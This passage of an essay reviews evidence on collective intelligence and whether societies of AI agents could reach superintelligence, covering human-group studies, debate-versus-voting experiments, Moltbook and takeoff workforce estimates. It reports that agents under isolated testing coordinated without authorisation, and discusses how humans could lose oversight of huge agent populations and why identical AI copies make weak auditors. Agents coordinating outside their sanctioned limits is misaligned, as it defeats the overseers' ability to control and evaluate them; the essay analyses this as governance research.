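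The best defence of the factor is a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, and how groups collaborated predicted that factor better than their members' skill did. Rowe and colleagues object that the analysis included only the team's own studies, about half of them unpublished. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed a dataset of the same size in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* and argued for a more complicated model, with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning.

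One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that the general factor appears on well-structured tasks, which have a single right answer, but not on open-ended ones. Blanchard and colleagues discuss evidence for this. If it is correct, the factor is less relevant to superintelligence, because much of the work people want from a superintelligence, such as choosing a research problem, is open-ended.

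Even if the factor were undisputed, it would show only that groups perform consistently across tasks, whether well or badly. Results from groups of up to five volunteers also offer no evidence that a collective could become superintelligent.

Applying the results to AI also assumes that collaboration matters as much among agents as among people. The volunteers were all human, whereas successive AI models can differ greatly in ability. A developer might therefore gain much more by replacing agents with better ones than by improving how the existing ones take turns.

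### Larger populations and accumulated culture

Research on culture deals with much larger groups. Nobody could invent a modern ship from scratch, but each generation can copy existing ships and improve them a little. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, innovation depends on how well connected people are, how accurately they copy one another and how much their ideas and practices differ. It doesn't depend on a specific inventor, just as a thought doesn't depend on a specific neuron.

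In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a model of part of this process. Everyone in a population of *N* people tries to copy its most skilled member. Most of them do worse than the expert, but a few do better through luck or insight, and a larger population has more of these successes. In each generation, average skill changes by:

−*a* + *b* × (0.58 + ln *N*)

Here *a* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and *b* is how much the copies vary. Skill declines in populations below about 600 people if *a* is seven times *b*, and below about 1,700 if *a* is eight times *b*.

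Henrich used the model to explain why the isolated Tasmanians, whom Kremer also discussed, seemed to have lost complex tools. His result assumes that learners strongly prefer to copy the most skilled people. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* describes the objection that the result may not hold if learners copy at random or follow social cues.

The evidence is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. But *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) showed that population size matters much less in models like Henrich's if complexity is defined differently.

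*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier designs. The planes flew further over successive generations only when each person saw a single design, and even then they improved about as much as those made by people practising alone. People who saw more designs may have had too much to remember. The paper also cites archaeological evidence that the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but kept making more complex things, including canoes and clothes.

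AI would change both numbers in Henrich's model. Software can be copied without error, so *a* could fall to zero, and even a small population of agents would keep all its skills. But copies of one model might also approach a problem similarly, making *b* small. If *a* is zero and *b* stays the same, a million agents improve only about twice as fast as a thousand, because the gain depends on the logarithm of *N*. The model wasn't meant for AI, but it illustrates how a much larger population can have only a modest advantage when all its members are trying to improve the same skill.

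### The analogy with major evolutionary transitions

Evans and colleagues also compare AI with what the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called the major transitions in evolution. In many of these transitions, living things that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Single cells evolved into bodies, for example, and some solitary insects evolved into colonies. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also included the emergence of human societies with language.

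These cases show that combining simpler units has repeatedly produced much more capable ones. Extending the pattern to AI assumes that it also holds when engineers, rather than natural selection, combine the units. The biologists listed only about eight transitions in nearly four billion years, so the analogy doesn't help predict when another will happen or how long it will take.

It is also less comforting than Evans and colleagues make it sound. They expect the new intelligence to be "deeply entangled with its forebears", meaning people. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They are still deeply entangled with their hosts, but have lost most of their genes and can't survive alone. People could likewise remain part of a larger intelligence without having much say in what it does.

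A human body is a collective of trillions of cells that nearly all carry the same genes. The cells specialise by using those genes differently, and because they share them, competing with each other brings little evolutionary advantage. The body resembles a company's copies of a single AI model at least as closely as it resembles a society of independent agents.

### Coordinated agents as one route among four

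In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat groups of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and AI that improves AI. The team, mainly at Google DeepMind, thinks all four could happen at once and reinforce one another.

Their standard for superintelligence requires a system to reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to finish perhaps ten times faster. The system could be one program or millions of copies working together.

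Agents have some advantages over people as members of a large organisation. They can save everything they have learned and pass it to other copies, and they can exchange information much faster than people can talk. A human chief executive needs layers of managers because she can't speak to every employee, whereas an AI executive might be able to. Agents could also coordinate without central direction by buying and selling services in a market.

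The number of agents could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply effective compute by about ten each year. If that continued for a decade, ten billion agents could run for every one that can run today. They stress that this rate is uncertain, and more advanced agents might each need much more compute.

It is harder to say what so many agents would achieve. Human organisations benefit from dividing up work and from having people with different skills. Genewein and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how far groups of identical language models can get the second benefit. A developer can tell one copy to act as a chemist and another as an economist, but the instruction doesn't teach either copy anything new about its subject. They write that today's groups often gain efficiency from working in parallel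 rather than from specialisation.

They also describe how specialisation could reinforce itself. Specialists use fewer resources, which leaves more for additional agents, and a larger group can support further specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. This loop would link what a superintelligence is made of to how fast it improves. But it works only if specialised agents are more efficient than general ones, and Genewein and colleagues don't know whether it will matter much for AI.

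Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI systems trained on human ideas might be unable to form fundamentally new concepts, which could keep each system near human level. Collectives could then matter more, because they suggest that a large, fast group of such systems could still become superintelligent. That seems plausible for problems that mainly need a lot of skilled work. If a problem needed a concept that none of the agents could form, adding more of them might not help.

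### Who would control a plural superintelligence

If Evans and colleagues are right that the next superintelligence is a society, it could still develop at almost any speed. Human institutions took centuries to develop, but agents that can copy themselves in seconds could reorganise much faster. Hanson expected even a fast takeoff to involve the whole economy. Evans and colleagues write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", but their definition of it doesn't require any particular speed.

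A society of agents can also have one owner or many. All the arrangements in the table could involve millions of agents.

| Arrangement | Different models | Who can change or switch off the models |
|---|---|---|
| One company runs copies of its own model | One | That company |
| Thousands of businesses rent agents from one developer | One | The developer |
| Several rival developers supply the agents | A few | Each developer, for its own model |
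| Many businesses and public bodies run their own models | Many | Each organisation, for its own model |

The evidence from human groups and evolution doesn't show which of these is most likely. In the first two, one company could retrain or stop every agent overnight.

Evans and colleagues make their strongest argument about institutions rather than predictions. They compare a common way of training AI, having people judge its answers, to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents that deal mostly with one another. Courts and markets manage large numbers of strangers by giving them defined roles. A trial needs a judge, lawyers and a jury, but many different people can fill those roles. Evans and colleagues want similar roles and procedures for agents, including rules for delegating tasks and ways to verify the results.

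They also want governments to use AI systems to check the ones used by companies and other branches of government. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could review another agency's risk assessments. Without such systems, they warn, financial regulators will send business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate AI trading systems that collude in complicated ways.

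These proposals could be worthwhile even if the forecast is wrong. Human institutions have long got useful work out of selfish or careless people, and they might do the same with unreliable AI. If a single dominant system would be dangerous, there is reason to build a plural society deliberately, whether or not evolution suggests that such a society will arise by itself.

An opponent can reply that a million fast copies of one model, all owned by one company, are a collective in name only. Employees can resign, leak documents or refuse an order, which limits what the head of an ordinary company can do. A company staffed entirely by copies of an obedient model would lack that protection, so its owner could have more power than any previous employer. If the model was not obedient, every copy might have the same fault.

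Identical agents are also poor checks on one another. Suppose 101 auditors each judge a case correctly 60% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60% of the time if they are copies that always agree. Copies of a real model would probably fall in between. A regulator that rented its auditing AI from the company it was auditing would have this problem as well as a conflict of interest.

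Evans and colleagues could accept most of this reply, since they ask for AI systems with different values, held by different institutions. But the social origins of intelligence won't produce this diversity by themselves, so governments would have to create it, for example by building their own models, buying from several independent developers or preventing one company from controlling most of the chips.

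Separate owners and models would still not guarantee that people stay in control. Rival agents could stop any one of them from taking over while people understood less and less of what the agents were doing. Evans and colleagues say that humans will remain in the loop, but even one trillion of the agents they expect would mean 125 for each person. Someone who supervised them for eight hours a day could give each one less than four minutes.

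## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Several AI agents may outperform one agent simply because together they do more work. A fairer experiment gives the group and the single agent the same compute. The single agent can then work longer or attempt the problem several times.

### Teams of up to four agents

In one of the broadest comparisons, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. The models worked alone or in teams of up to four agents, which the researchers organised in four ways:

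- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and the system joins their results together without comparing them.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the work with one another.
- In a centralised team, a coordinating agent divides up the work and checks the results.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the other agents talk directly.

The table gives average success rates.

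| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
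| Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Across all the tasks and types of team, the average effect of using a team was a relative loss of 0.3%, but there was a large gain in finance and a large loss in Minecraft.

Financial analysis divides easily into parts. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies the company's operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent had to do these jobs in turn and tended to run out of steps before it had looked at enough sources.

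Making a wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, put the stone on the grid and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The second job was unnecessary because every agent could already see the inventory. Each step also depends on the current state of the game, which a single agent keeps in one continuous memory. Team members have to describe that state to one another in messages that omit details and use up their budget.

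Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement the same maximum number of steps, but this didn't equalize compute. They report that the teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) as the single agent. The losses are therefore more convincing than the gains, because the Minecraft teams did worse despite using more tokens, while extra tokens may explain some of the improvement in finance.

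Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The general idea is plausible, since a good agent leaves less room for improvement, but the threshold is imprecise because it is a ratio of two estimates, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The office tasks are also an exception, because the best team improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

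Their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the cases they held back to test it. Those cases came from the same six sets of tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model would do on a new kind of work. Small differences in the table don't mean much either. For software and command-line work, each model attempted only 20 tasks under each arrangement, so one extra success raised its score by five points.

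Larger teams have been harder to run efficiently. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests on building applications, tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. The title refers to Fred Brooks's observation that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Tokens per agent measure cost rather than quality, so a team of twenty might still produce better software than a team of eight, at a higher price.

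### Debate and voting

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and can then revise their own. After one or more rounds, the majority answer becomes the group's answer. Early studies found that debate did better than a single attempt by one model, but a single attempt uses far less compute. A better comparison is a majority vote among several independent answers from the same model.

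*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting using 23 small, openly available models. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the control was a vote among nine separate answers. On four sets of questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, the average scores were 80.4% for a single attempt, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for voting. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting because the agents kept rereading one another's answers.

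An earlier study by Choi and colleagues shows the effect of discussion even more clearly. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a review of such experiments, gives the study's averages over 14 combinations of model and test. A single attempt scored 67.0%, and a debate between five agents scored 71.5%. A vote on the answers the five agents gave before reading each other's scored 74.7%, so the discussion lowered the group's score by 3.2 points.

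This can happen even if agents are more likely to correct a mistake than to abandon a right answer. Suppose that in each round 20% of the agents who are wrong become right, and 10% of those who are right become wrong. If half of them are right at the start, 55% are right after one round. But if 80% are right at the start, only 76% are right after one round, because four times as many agents start out right as wrong. With these rates, accuracy always moves towards two-thirds.

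Mistakes are also harder to notice when agents agree with one another. In an experiment with a small Llama model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that five debating agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with only 2.4% when five answers were produced separately.

His review covers nine studies with 474 comparisons between a group and either repeated sampling or a single agent with a matched budget. The group did no better in 74% of the comparisons and scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. He points out that six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't measure how often groups fail in general.

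The clearest exception in the review is *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026). With comparable compute, the best scores were 68.7% for repeated sampling, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for a "mixture of agents", in which models combine and improve on earlier models' answers over several rounds. The top-scoring mixture used five models, so some of its advantage may come from having more than one model available. A mixture that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested, built from a single small model, scored 7.2 points below repeated sampling.

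One agent can also use its compute to check its own work. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a test on difficult academic questions. A single Qwen model told to work carefully and verify its answer scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while a debate between Qwen agents scored 60.7% using 17,401 tokens.

These experiments are stronger evidence against having agents talk to each other than against using many agents. A majority vote among nine copies of a model is a simple collective whose members never talk. Voting can't help much on questions the model usually gets wrong. But it is often a better use of compute than discussion, and any claim that agents benefit from talking should be backed by evidence that discussion outperforms voting.

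### Differences between the agents

Copies of a model that read the same question have the same information, so discussion can help them use it better but can't add to it. Ferreira and colleagues tried three ways of making debaters more different: varying the randomness of their answers, giving them different personalities and using different models.

None of these made debate better than voting. Varying the randomness had almost no effect. The personalities, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, made the models less accurate. Three nearly identical personalities lowered accuracy the most, by 7.3 points on common-sense questions, while very different ones lowered it somewhat less. The problem therefore seems to be asking a small model to play any character at all.

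Teams of different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. But the mixed teams still scored about one point lower than a vote among the same models with the same number of answers. The models in these experiments were small, and more capable ones may be better at recognising a good argument. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because the best models get nearly all of these questions right, which leaves little for debate to improve.

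Groups should have the greatest advantage when each member knows something the others don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle about choosing one of four candidates. All five agents saw the same four facts favouring the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six facts favouring the right one. To solve the puzzle, the agents had to share what only some of them knew.

All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of the puzzles, and the group chose correctly 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single copy of the same model that saw all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. Voting did even worse than debate. Five separate votes were right in 7.7% of cases and thirty votes in only 1%, because most agents had been misled in the same way and adding votes made their shared mistake more likely to win.

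Psychologists have found the same weakness in people, who tend to discuss what everybody already knows. An agent could probably learn to report the facts that only it has, or a program could collect them. A company with a very large amount of information might then gain a lot from dividing it among agents. But when one agent can read everything, dividing the information creates a problem that the single agent wouldn't have.

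### A "society" inside one model

Evans and colleagues, who argue from evolution that superintelligence will be plural, also cite experiments on debate inside a single model. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (January 2026), by Junsol Kim, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others, reports these experiments. The researchers used another language model to label conversational behaviour in the models' written reasoning, such as asking and answering a question, changing perspective or reconciling two views. They found much more of it in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 than in ordinary chatbots.

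The researchers then identified a pattern of activity inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that was associated with expressions of surprise in conversation. Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from about 27% to 55%. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models only for correct answers during training, and the models' reasoning became more conversational. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues.

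This style of reasoning can help a model reach the right answer, and the interventions are stronger evidence of this than a correlation would be. "Society" describes the style rather than a group of agents. All the voices come from one model, have access to the same text and disappear when the answer is finished.

The interventions also don't establish that separate points of view cause the improvement. A model that writes "Wait, that can't be right" is checking its work, and checking might help just as much without a second point of view. Researchers could train one model to check its reasoning in a monologue and another to do it in dialogue, with the same number of checks. If the dialogue model still did better, that would be better evidence that the improvement has a social cause. Either way, the result gives developers a reason to train one model to argue with itself, which takes less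 compute than having several agents reread one another's messages.

### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents write posts and comment on each other's. It attracted enormous interest at first. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) analyses its first twelve days, using a dataset of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments.

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a population, by then more than two million agents, was collectively intelligent. They posted problems through accounts that looked like those of ordinary agents and watched how the others responded. They required the group to outperform its best member, a far lower standard than Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence.

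| Problem | Posts | Posts with no reply | What the replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer to 4 questions |
| School mathematics with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90% | 11 correct answers in 12 attempts |
| Continuing a count | 50 | 70% | 6 correct replies out of 17 |

GPT-5.2 answered 7% of the exam questions correctly by itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. The society scored under 0.2%, mainly because almost no agents replied. Of the 35 questions that received comments, four had at least one correct comment, while the two models alone got five and seven right. With so few questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

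To see whether the discussion contained useful hints, Li and colleagues also removed any comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models. Three models did better, five did worse and one stayed the same. More than three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

The results for school mathematics are the most informative. Agents that attempted the problem nearly always succeeded in combining facts from several comments, so they were capable of this kind of collaboration, but they seldom took part. Nobody had given them a reason to answer exam questions, and people on a social network might not answer many either. The test shows that intelligence doesn't appear automatically when two million agents share a website, but it didn't test agents that an employer had organised to do a job.

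Three of the same researchers had earlier examined ordinary behaviour on Moltbook in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (February 2026). They tracked changes in the content and vocabulary of posts and found that the average subject matter soon stabilised, but individual agents hardly changed in response to those they interacted with, and no stable group of influential agents emerged. The agents did very little of the learning from one another that lets cultures accumulate knowledge.

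Agents can cooperate much more when they share a task. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was supposed to be testing in isolation communicated and coordinated without authorisation. This is evidence of large-scale coordination, but not of superintelligence.

### The workforce inside takeoff models

Research on groups of agents and research on takeoff usually appear in separate papers, but models of an intelligence explosion already include a collective, because they assume a company can run a huge number of automated researchers at once.

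Chan and colleagues estimate how many by dividing the number of tokens a company can generate by the number one researcher needs. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens a day. On a test of AI research, models produced an average of about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the calculation treats as one researcher's working day. The result is:

10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

The estimate is 20 million researchers, but it could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million.

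The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will need about as much compute to run as today's systems. If they needed a thousand times as much, the same chips could run only 20,000 of them, which is still more than the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year as chips and software improve. At that rate, a thousandfold difference would disappear in about five years.

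The calculation also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving nothing for its customers, and makes no separate allowance for coordination. If organising the researchers into teams multiplied token use by 1.6 to 6.2, as it did in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the 20 million researchers would fall to between 3 million and 12.5 million. This reduction is large but within the margin of error, and it still leaves millions of researchers.

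How much faster they would make research is much less certain. If research speed is proportional to the size of the workforce raised to the power λ, a thousand times as many researchers would have these effects:

| λ | Increase in research speed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times |
| 0.2 | 4 times |

The experiments with teams and debates test whether dividing a fixed amount of compute between agents helps. They don't measure λ, which is about the effect of adding more researchers. A company could get a large benefit from a million agents even if each worked best alone. But the experiments suggest that λ depends on the kind of work. It would probably be high for testing thousands of unrelated ideas and low for a project in which each experiment depends on the last.

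The formula may also fail for very large workforces. Chan and colleagues make this point, citing economist Philip Trammell's "The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D" (July 2026), on the limits to doing research in parallel. If λ is constant and above zero, the formula implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make progress infinitely fast. But a project that needs fifty day-long experiments, each designed using the result of the last, will take at least fifty days with any number of researchers. Past some point, adding researchers would therefore speed up research less than the formula predicts. This makes the table most doubtful for workforces as large as the one in the estimate.

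A sudden increase in the workforce is also a one-time gain unless the researchers' discoveries lead to more or better researchers. Suppose they never do, and that λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so software that is twice as good is twice as hard to improve. A thousandfold workforce then makes progress 32 times as fast at first, but the pace returns to its original level once the software is 32 times as good. If the software was originally doubling in quality every 4.5 months, it would reach that point in about six months.

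Even if the discoveries did enlarge the workforce, acceleration would be hard to sustain with a λ of only 0.2, because β would have to be below 0.2.
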